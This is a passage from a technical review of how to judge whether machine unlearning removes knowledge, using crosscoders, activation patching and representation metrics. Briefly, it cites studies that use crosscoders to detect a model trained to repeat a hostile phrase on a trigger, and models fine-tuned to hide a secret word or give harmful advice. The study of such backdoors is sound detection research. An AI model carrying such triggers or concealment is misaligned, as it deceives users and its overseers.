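An R near 1 means the feature is specific to the original model, an R near 0 means it is specific to the unlearned model, and an R near 0.5 means the two models share it. If the feature's norm is 1.8 in the original model and 0.2 in the unlearned model, R is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9.

Whether this feature counts as lost depends on the cut-off. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive only if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this one would not be exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. On their scale the same feature scores about 0.06, which is within their range for features found only in the first model.

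Lindsey and colleagues tested the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest formed a clearly separate group shared by both. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers called the results preliminary.

The norms also don't measure changes in direction. Almost all the shared features in that experiment pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An unlearning method could similarly change a feature's direction so that later layers no longer respond to it. The relative norm would still be near 0.5, so an evaluator should also check the cosine between the two decoder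 vectors.

### How a shared feature can look lost

Features that appear only in the original model are the most interesting for studying unlearning, because unlearning may have removed them. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when both models have it.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 3 to the original model's activations whenever it is active, and one of length 0.4 to the unlearned model's. If its activation is fixed at 1 and λ is 1, training minimises (c − y)² + y for each model, where c is the true length and y is the decoder norm. The minimum is at y = c − ½, or at zero if c is less than ½. The decoder norms are therefore 2.5 and 0, so R is exactly 1, although the true lengths give 3/3.4 ≈ 0.88. An evaluator would conclude that unlearning had removed the feature when it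 had only weakened it.

The second error, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with activation 2 and decoder norms of 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two features that are active on the same inputs, both with activation 2, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training may therefore split a concept that both models represent into one feature that seems lost and another that seems new.

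To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. They take a feature that seems specific to one model and find the multiple of it that best fits the other model's reconstruction error. They then divide this multiple by the corresponding one for the first model. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is absent from the other model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. A second ratio uses the reconstructions instead of the errors and shows whether other features carry the same information.

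They applied the check to Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with its chat-tuned version. With the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only one, although the two were often active on different text.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of activations. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of f(‖d_O‖ + ‖d_U‖) and sets all other activations to zero. Because the loss no longer penalises the norms, it does not push a weak but useful decoder vector to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of these activations where a shared feature would use one. With k = 100, most of the chat-only features passed the check. Minder and colleagues found similar results with two Llama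 models.

They also tested whether the features accounted for differences in behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that the norms ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in predictions over nine early tokens of each response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap than the higher-ranked half, so its norms were a poor guide to which features affected behaviour.

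Even a good crosscoder leaves much unexplained. Over whole responses, using all the features closed only 59% of the gap. The rest depended on parts of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. Traces of forgotten data could also remain in those parts, so a feature's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that unlearning removed it. Minder and colleagues also focused on features gained in chat-tuning and left the lost ones largely unexplored, but an unlearning evaluation would need to examine both.

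### Why shared features crowd out specific ones

The joint loss also favours shared features over those found in only one model when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, as it usually is. A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error in both models. Under an L1 penalty, its penalty is also twice as large, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that its net benefit is still doubled, provided that the feature lowers the error by more than the penalty it adds. BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example by Minder and colleagues, a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it takes precedence over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in just one.

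A model-specific feature has to carry a lot of information to be included in the dictionary. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data when a dictionary with 1,024 entries had to represent 700 true features, but it disappeared when a dictionary with 4,096 entries had to represent 450.

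They also found nearly identical numbers of exclusive features in the two models of a pair, a pattern that did not appear in their synthetic data, possibly because both models have the same features but activate them in slightly different contexts. If so, a crosscoder could show about as many new features as lost ones after unlearning that only shifted when existing features were active.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose reserving part of the dictionary for shared features. They forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to use the same decoder vector for both models and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common, and the features exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. When one model had been trained to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to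 that behaviour.

Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, introduced by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. They fix the decoder vectors of the A features at zero for model B, and vice versa, so errors in reconstructing one model do not affect the features reserved for the other. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of the two models, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was small.

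It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in one model's section. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where overlooking a difference is worse than investigating a false lead. The trade-off looks worse for testing whether unlearning removed something, because a shared concept in the original model's section would count as evidence of removal. Researchers cannot use the relative norm to detect this mistake, because the design fixes that norm at 0 or 1 for every exclusive feature.

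Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test when they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models by adding the direction to their activations, and had a third language model judge how similarly their behaviour changed. The dedicated design produced more features whose effect did not transfer. Researchers could use the same test to check whether an unlearned model has really lost a feature.

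### Narrow changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that these designs still fail when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. A feature that activates rarely or weakly contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so training rarely gives it a place in the dictionary, even though it may control the behaviour that the fine-tuning introduced.

Unlearning is likely to produce changes of this kind, because the facts about one person affect a tiny share of ordinary text, and many methods include a term that limits changes to the model's behaviour on everything else. The argument is weaker for methods that cause broad damage, such as SCRUB and SSD, which damaged the retained classes in the image experiments. The claim is also an inference, because none of the ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments had undergone unlearning.

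Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(x_F − x_B) − Σ f(d_F − d_B)‖².

Here B is the base model, F is the fine-tuned model, and the sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared features. Features that matter to the difference now lower the loss even if they hardly affect either reconstruction. To strengthen the signal, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the texts through both models.

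They tested Delta-Crosscoder on models with up to 9 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice, hide a secret word or prefer cats. For each model, they steered with the three features that leaned most strongly towards the fine-tuned side. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature tied to the new behaviour in all ten cases, compared with six for designated shared features and four for BatchTopK with k = 400. When they compared a Llama model with an exact copy of itself, every relative norm in the unreserved part of the dictionary was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term did not create false differences.

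To apply this to unlearning, an evaluator looking for lost features would have to inspect the opposite end of the scale, where features are more specific to the original model. The training text should probably also include the forget set, because general prompts would seldom mention the forgotten people.

### Predicting side effects with MNEME

One crosscoder study, *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), did examine unlearned models. It used a BatchTopK crosscoder to predict which other subjects a language model gets worse at after unlearning hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied RMU to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove the dangerous biology in WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy on WMDP fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while general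 accuracy stayed at about 52%.

They then trained a separate crosscoder for each pair of original and unlearned models. Each crosscoder used activations from layer 14 and had between 98,000 and 120,000 features, with an average of 100 active per input. They trained the crosscoders on 200 million word pieces from the Pile, a large general text collection, so the method needed no access to the forget set. The crosscoders explained over 95% of the variance in the activations.

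Features were classified as specific to one model or shared by the relative sizes of their decoder norms. A larger language model wrote a short description of each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly, then reduced the description to a label such as "chemistry". One description mentioned the properties and reactions of molecules, including their optical activity. Another mentioned numbers, codes and abbreviations in formal texts but was labelled "law", so the labels can be imprecise.

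Finally, Kassem and colleagues matched each label to the closest subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields, and compared these predictions with the subjects in which accuracy had actually dropped. Four subjects were among the ten largest drops in both of the models for which they list results:

| Subject | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after |
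|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 74.6% | 25.7% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Virology | 51.8% | 28.3% | 53.0% | 25.9% |
| College biology | 73.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% | 63.2% |
| College chemistry | 45.0% | 39.0% | 49.0% | 45.0% |

The same method had different side effects in the two models. Llama lost nearly all its measurable knowledge of professional medicine, while Zephyr's score fell by about nine percentage points in that subject and 21 in computer security.

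Kassem and colleagues report that MNEME predicted the affected subjects with 96% accuracy for the smaller Llama model and 92% for the larger one. For Zephyr, the paper's text gives 98% but its chart shows 88%. Choosing subjects at random scored 47%, and GPT-4o's guesses scored between 41% and 47%.

These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because they measure recall, the share of affected subjects that MNEME predicted. A method that predicted damage to every subject would score 100%, because recall does not count false alarms. For the unlearning experiment, Kassem and colleagues do not report how many of the predicted subjects were unaffected, so the results do not show whether MNEME can distinguish damaged subjects from undamaged ones.

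The definition of an affected subject is also vague because it sets no minimum drop in accuracy. Zephyr's accuracy in college physics fell from 50.0% to 47.1%, which is about three questions on a test of roughly a hundred, and a drop of that size could be due to chance.

Kassem and colleagues also report that as forgetting increased, for example from 10% to 50%, the distribution of decoder norms shifted towards smaller values and performance worsened. They take this as a sign that unlearning progressively suppresses or removes features of the original model. They give no plot or numbers for the shift, and do not explain what the percentages refer to.

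Smaller norms are not enough to tell whether unlearning suppressed features or removed them, and they might not reflect a loss of particular features at all. Minder and colleagues found that their chat model had larger activations overall than its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms. Unlearning that slightly reduced all activations could cause a similar shift in the opposite direction.

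MNEME compares the original and unlearned models but not a retrained one, so it cannot show whether the side effects are failures of unlearning. A model trained without data on dangerous pathogens might also be worse at virology, in which case some of the loss would match retraining. A drop in law or physics would be harder to explain this way, but checking would still require a retrained model.

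The evidence is also correlational, as Kassem and colleagues acknowledge. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, they stated that "retraining on high-activation samples", which appears to mean further training of the altered model, partly reverses the side effects. The published abstract omits this claim.

MNEME was also not designed to test whether the target knowledge had gone. Its crosscoders were trained on general text, which rarely contains the hazardous details, so they may have no feature for those details. Kassem and colleagues note that rare capabilities may require extra training text on the topic. The Delta-Crosscoder results suggest that the risk of having no relevant feature is greater when unlearning removes something small, such as the facts about a few people, than when it removes a whole field like hazardous biology.

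### A crosscoder with three decoders

A single crosscoder could cover the original, unlearned and retrained models. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method works for any number of models, and they trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. None of the crosscoder studies discussed here trained one on an original, unlearned and retrained model together, so the comparison below is hypothetical.

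With activations x_O, x_U and x_R for the three models, the reconstruction loss would be

‖x_O − x̂_O‖² + ‖x_U − x̂_U‖² + ‖x_R − x̂_R‖²,

and BatchTopK would keep the features with the largest values of f(‖d_O‖ + ‖d_U‖ + ‖d_R‖). Dividing each norm by the sum of the three gives each model's share of the feature. A feature that all three models have equally would have shares of one third each.

Suppose a feature has norms of 2.0 in the original model, 1.8 in the unlearned model and 0.2 in the retrained model, so its shares of the total norm are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. A crosscoder trained only on the first two models would give it a relative norm of 2.0/3.8 ≈ 0.53 and classify it as shared. This comparison would not show that retraining almost eliminates the feature while unlearning barely changes it.

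| Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A general feature that survives both procedures |
| High | Low | Low | Unlearning removed what retraining also lacks |
| High | High | Low | A leftover from the forgotten data |
| High | Low | High | Damage to a feature that retraining keeps |
| Low | Low | High | A feature of retraining that unlearning did not build |
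| Low | High | High | Unlearning built a feature that retraining also develops |
| Low | High | Low | A by-product of the unlearning method |

The XOR feature in the toy model by Dolgova and colleagues would belong in the fifth row if an unlearning method failed to build it. RMU might produce a feature that belongs in the last row, because its random target vector has no role in the original or retrained model.

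The bias towards shared features would distort this comparison. The original and unlearned models probably share many features that the retrained model lacks, and these would tend to displace features that only retraining produces. Reserving part of the dictionary for the retrained model could help, but it risks false positives.

Retrained models vary, so the crosscoder would need decoders for several of them to show which features appear consistently. A feature that seems to be left over after unlearning should also appear in other models trained on the full data with different seeds, and it should be active on the forget set.

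The checks for two models would still be necessary. Latent scaling could test whether a decoder norm near zero means the feature is really absent from that model. Comparing decoder directions would be informative for the original and unlearned models, which share their starting weights, but not for a retrained model that started from different weights. A crosscoder trained on a single middle layer could miss suppression in later layers, so the comparison should include those too.

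Even a clear leftover feature would show only that the unlearned model still represents something that retraining would have removed. To find out whether the feature can still influence the model's answers, researchers would need to change it and observe the output.

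## Putting original features back into an unlearned model

Researchers test whether an unlearned model can still use a feature of the forgotten data by running the original model on an input and copying some of its activations into the unlearned model at the same layer. The unlearned model's remaining layers then finish the computation. If they produce the forgotten answer, they can still turn the copied activations into that answer.

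Copying in the original model's activations doesn't test the layers below the copy, because it overwrites their output. Suppose the lower layers of an unlearned model no longer link a person to Vienna. The original model's activations contain that link, so copying them in may bring "Vienna" back even though the unlearned model had lost it.

### Restoring class features in a vision transformer

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used an intervention of this kind to sort unlearning methods into those that suppress a class and those that remove it, which they call deletion. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The class to forget was birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. They compared 12 methods, including retraining from the pretrained weights on the retain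 set alone.

They first looked for features specific to the forgotten class, using sparse autoencoders that keep only the K strongest features active (K was 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette). After discarding features that were always or never active, they gave each remaining feature an F1 score. This combines precision P, the share of the feature's activations that occur on birds, with recall R, the share of birds on which it is active:

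F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a feature is active on 80% of birds, but only half of its activations are on birds, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62. They kept the 20 highest-scoring features for birds and the 40 highest-scoring for petrol pumps. To check the selection, they removed these features. At layers 8, 9 and 10, accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than a quarter of a point.

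The unlearned model's features might be in a different order from the original's, so the researchers paired the two sets using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall one-to-one matching. The algorithm gives every original feature a partner, even if that feature no longer exists in the unlearned model.

They then ran the same image through both models and replaced the unlearned value of each selected feature with

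h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned).

Setting α to 1 would restore the original value exactly, but Jang and colleagues set it to 10, so the formula adds ten times the activation that unlearning removed. If a feature has an activation of 2 in the original model and 1.5 in the unlearned one, the new value is 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the same feature is inactive in the unlearned model, the new value is 0 + 10 × 2 = 20.

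Finally, they decoded the altered features into activations, passed these through the rest of the unlearned model and counted how many forgotten images it labelled correctly. The table gives the results for eight of the 12 methods. L1-Sparse fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. CF-K fine-tunes only some layers, while EU-K resets layers and retrains them.

| Model | Birds, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Petrol pumps, layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
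|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 95.9% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 97.1% | 100% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 38.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 51.6% | 82.3% |
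| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class and that EU-K deletes it. They recommend that developers change the intermediate layers directly, for example by resetting them.

### Why the retrained model recovers

The retrained model never trained on CIFAR-10's bird images, yet it recovered more of them than SalUn did at all three layers. A high recovery, such as SalUn's 96.3%, therefore cannot by itself show that unlearning left a residue of the forget set, since the retrained model reached 99.4% without ever having that set.

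An excess over the retrained model could, but on CIFAR-10 the excess is at most 4.3 percentage points. On ImageNette, L1-Sparse exceeds the retrained model by 41 points at layer 8, while random labels and SCRUB fall far below it. Jang and colleagues report results for only one forgotten class per dataset and don't report how much results vary across retrained models, so even the 41-point gap might partly reflect retraining variation.

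The paper attributes the retrained model's recovery to features inherited from pretraining. This is plausible, since ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of bird and probably petrol pumps. Retraining from a checkpoint pretrained on that dataset removes the influence of the fine-tuning images but leaves everything the model learned earlier.

A model retrained this way is the right reference for untraining the fine-tuning images, but unlearning the concept of birds would need a reference model that was also pretrained without birds. Jang and colleagues are in effect pursuing the second aim when they recommend resetting layers to remove pretrained knowledge. Kaleem avoids this ambiguity by using invented people, whom the base model could not have known. The retrained models named the right city for 2% to 6% of them, no better than guessing.

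The recovery could also occur because the intervention itself supplies the information. For every bird photograph, the experimenters run the original model, which recognises birds, and feed its bird features into the retrained model at up to ten times their usual strength. The retrained model may only be passing on the original model's answer.

Copied activations can supply facts that the receiving model never learned. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and fine-tuned a second copy on the same set without 5% of those authors. While the second model was predicting each piece of an answer about a missing author, they replaced its activations at the current position in one layer with those of the first model. The second model predicted 61% of the pieces correctly on its own and all of them with the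 copied activations. It had never seen the missing facts, so they must have come from the first model's activations.

Kim and colleagues distinguish the layers that form an answer from the later layers that read it out. The layer at which the first stage ends varied widely between texts. They point out that even a model that never learned a fact can read it out when it is supplied, so unlearning should disrupt only the formation stage. On this view, the later layers' ability to use a supplied answer is not a defect, because the ideal unlearned model has it too.

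Pretraining would also matter under this explanation. The original and retrained vision models started from the same weights, so their upper layers probably represent similar things with similar directions. The retrained model could therefore have inherited upper layers that can use the original's bird features, whether or not its own lower layers produce them.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the label. Developers normally add an output for each class when they fine-tune a pretrained model, but the retrained model would have had no training examples linking bird features to the bird output. Its training would only have kept that output low for the other nine classes. Activations pushed far from anything those classes produce might then get the label "bird" by default. This is a guess, because Jang and colleagues don't describe how they set up the retrained model's output layer.

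### When nothing comes back

EU-K's score of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a developer unlearns birds by changing only the final classifier, as Gao and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. This would count as suppression under Jang and colleagues' concept. Every feature at layers 8, 9 and 10 would be identical to the original's, so the difference h_original − h_unlearned would be zero and the formula would change nothing. Accuracy on birds would stay at 0%, and the test would classify a clear case of suppression as deletion.

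This may have happened with EU-K. In the version that Goel and co-authors introduced, the developer resets only the last k layers and freezes the earlier ones. Jang and colleagues do not report k. If they used the same method and the reset began above layer 8, layer 8 would still have its original features. If the reset covered the layers under test, the score of zero might mean that the newly trained upper layers cannot use the original model's features. Either way, the score does not show that the unlearned model's own activations no longer encode birds.

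For CF-K, the intervention at layer 8 reduced accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1%. For Bad-T, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set, accuracy fell from 9.5% to 0.5%. Restoring original bird features should not make a model worse at recognising birds, so a low score after restoration can mean that the intervention broke the computation. The autoencoder may lose information when it reconstructs the activations, or the factor of ten may push them outside the range that the later layers can handle.

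### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct check for inherited features is to test, without any intervention, whether a linear probe on the retrained model's own activations can distinguish birds from the other classes. Experimenters could also change the source of the copied features, or the model that receives them, to find out where the recovered answer comes from.

| Experiment on the retrained model | Expected if its own inherited features bring birds back | Expected if the copied values bring birds back |
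|---|---|---|
| Multiply its own bird features by ten, using nothing from the original | Birds return | Birds do not return |
| Copy bird features from a bird photograph while it processes a truck | It still mostly answers "truck" | It answers "bird" |
| Start from weights pretrained without any birds | Recovery falls sharply | Recovery stays high, if the later layers can still read the copied features |

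Both explanations could be partly right, in which case these experiments would give intermediate results. The first experiment is also the best test for the unlearned models, because any birds that return must come from information those models still hold.

Running the original procedure at several strengths would also help. If an unlearned model recovered at α = 1 and retrained models recovered only at α = 10, the unlearned model would be a better candidate for leftover knowledge. Jang and colleagues checked that removing the selected features destroys recognition, but they do not report trying to restore it with random features of the same strength. Dolgova and colleagues included a random control when they injected retrained features into unlearned models.

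### Earlier restorations in language models

Researchers had restored parts of unlearned language models before. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which components produce the apparent forgetting. A transformer layer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward component, whose output is a weighted sum

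m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

The value vectors v are part of the model's weights, and each one makes certain words more likely. The coefficients m depend on the input and determine how much each value vector contributes. Many researchers think a model stores facts in the value vectors.

Hong and colleagues worked with LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model they chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, and unlearned them with gradient difference or with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. They then restored the coefficients, the value vectors or the attention outputs, five consecutive layers at a time. Their Knowledge Recovery Score is

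1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration),

where the error is the average squared difference from the original model's output scores over the next 30 word pieces. If restoration reduces the error from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs gave scores above 0.3, but this also changes the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues held the other components fixed, attention alone reached only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while the coefficients still reached 0.8. They concluded that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

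The value-vector result shows that changes to these vectors are not what blocks the answer. But a model can have intact value vectors and still lack a fact. A vector that promotes the word "Rowling" helps little unless something links it to a question about the author of Harry Potter, and the coefficients provide that link. Hong and colleagues took the coefficients from the original model as it processed the same question. They had no retrained model for comparison, so the high scores are open to the same objection as the recovery of birds. Making one would have required pretraining a language model without Harry Potter.

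### Reversing the direction of the copy

A later test by three of Jang's co-authors largely answers this objection. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) copies activations from the unlearned model into the original. The original can decode the forgotten answer if the activations contain it, so the result depends on what the unlearned model's own layers have produced.

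To compute the Unlearning Depth Score, researchers give the original model a question with the correct answer, replace its activations at one layer in the positions where it predicts that answer, and measure how far the answer's average log-probability falls. The drop is Δ_R when the new activations come from a retrained model and Δ_U when they come from the unlearned model. The ratio Δ_U/Δ_R, limited to between 0 and 1, is the share of the knowledge missing from the unlearned model at that layer. The score is the average of these ratios over the layers where Δ_R exceeds 0.05, weighted by Δ_R. If two layers have Δ_R values of 1 and 3 and Δ_U values of 0.5 and 0.6, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/4 ≈ 0.28.

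Tests on models with a known training history support the score. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the original scored 0.002, a version trained without a tenth of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. In a larger comparison, Lee and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget set and 30 without it. If one model is drawn at random from each group, the score ranks the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens and 65% for CKA. The cut-off that best separated the groups was 0.77. This suggests that models trained without the forget set can score well below 1, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that a tenth of the knowledge remains.

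They applied the score to 150 unlearned versions of this model, made with eight methods on TOFU. Among the best settings of each method, as judged by outputs, training the model to say "I don't know" scored lowest, at 0.25, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on altered versions of its own predictions, scored highest, at 0.87. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67. These intermediate values don't fit a simple division into suppression and deletion. One "I don't know" model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other kind of question.

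Researchers can also compare both directions of copying with reading the activations directly. In one example, a model had unlearned that an author wrote historical fiction. Reading the activations with the logit lens gave a removal score of 0.80, but copying them into the original model gave 0.21. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations so that the output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

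The retrained model is needed mainly to give the score a scale. Lee and colleagues also averaged Δ_U over all layers and examples without using the retrained model, and this average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. An evaluator could therefore compare methods without retraining, but could not tell how close any of them came to the retrained level.

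Damaged activations can also produce a high score. The ratio is capped at 1, so activations that have lost the answer and activations that unlearning has scrambled can both score 1. For example, because of RMU's random target vector, the original model's later layers might be unable to use the activations even if some of the information remained. Copying the unlearned model's activations for retained facts into the original model would help to check for this. If those answers also became unlikely, the two models' activations would no longer be compatible, and the score for the forgotten facts would be little evidence of whether the knowledge had gone.

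## How representations change during unlearning and relearning

The comparisons so far look at models after unlearning has finished. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during a run, can also show the order in which its outputs and features changed. They can show whether the model moved towards the retrained model at all, and whether it came close and then moved past it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

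| Unlearning steps | Accuracy on forget set | Distance from original | Distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the first 100 steps, the answers mostly disappear while the features barely change, which looks like suppression. By step 200 the features resemble those of the retrained model, and by step 300 they have overshot them. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would conclude that the method never approached retraining. Gradient ascent overshoots similarly in the XOR model of Dolgova and colleagues, where the balance between the two features briefly matches the retrained model's before passing it.

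Several 2026 studies fill in parts of such a table for language models, but none reports internal measurements for the last column.

### Single and repeated unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared the internals of language models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Because of the cost, they did not retrain any models without the forget set. Their main model, Yi-6B, unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code, while Qwen2.5-7B unlearned mathematics problems. They used gradient ascent, NPO and random labels, and also tried the first two with an added term to protect the retain set.

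In single unlearning, the model received one request to forget some data. In continual unlearning, it received up to 100, each applied to the model produced by the previous request. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on as much data as the forget set contained.

A single unlearning request did limited damage. With gradient ascent at the highest learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 58.2% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 49.5% on the retain set. The paper's text reports a drop of only 2% to 5% on the retain set, which doesn't match its own figures for this method. Relearning brought forget-set accuracy back to about 77% for some methods, and the internal measurements hardly changed at any stage.

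Xu and colleagues used four kinds of internal measurement:

- **PCA similarity** is the cosine between a layer's strongest principal component in the original model and in the altered one.
- **PCA shift** tracks the layer's average activation along the original model's two strongest components. If the average moves by 3 along one and 4 along the other, it has moved a distance of 5. Averaging this over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
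- **CKA** compares how the two models arrange the same inputs, as in the image experiments.
- **Fisher information** averages, for each weight, the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the data. A high value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change the predictions.

Unlike CKA, PCA shift detects a movement shared by all inputs. Fisher information describes the weights' influence on the output rather than the representations.

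After 100 requests, these measurements differed between runs whose behaviour was similarly poor. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with distances measured on forget-set text and averaged over four seeds.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
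| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy on the retain set collapsed in all three runs, so Xu and colleagues call the forgetting catastrophic. They call it reversible in the first two runs and irreversible in the third, where CKA with the original model dropped close to zero in most layers and stayed there after relearning. Fisher information in that run also fell by orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers.

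The number of requests mattered as well as the learning rate. At the highest rate, relearning restored forget accuracy to 70.5% after six requests but to only 2.1% after 100.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mean PCA distance can predict, before relearning, whether a model will recover. It does so in the table, but no single threshold works across models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 33.9 after gradient ascent at a high learning rate and recovered to 0.2% accuracy. Qwen3-14B had a larger distance, 40.4, after a milder run and recovered to 77.0%. The measure doesn't adjust for the size of a model's activations, which may explain the difference.

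The distance can also be misleading within one model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO at a high learning rate produced a distance of 1.3, and relearning raised forget accuracy to only 43.6%. Gradient ascent at a lower learning rate produced a distance of 2.6, yet accuracy recovered to 77.2%. Because the distance uses only two directions per layer, it evidently leaves out some of the damage that affects recovery.

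### Recovery and new learning

Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the model that data again, so a return to high accuracy does not prove that the unlearned model still held it. Even a model that had never seen the data would improve. Some runs ended above the original accuracy of 78.9%, and one reached 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but extra training on the same texts would be a simpler explanation.

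They also tried relearning on other text, which is more informative. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000006, Yi-6B had 0% accuracy on the forget set. The table shows its accuracy on that set after relearning on different sources, and gives the amount of data as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
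| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

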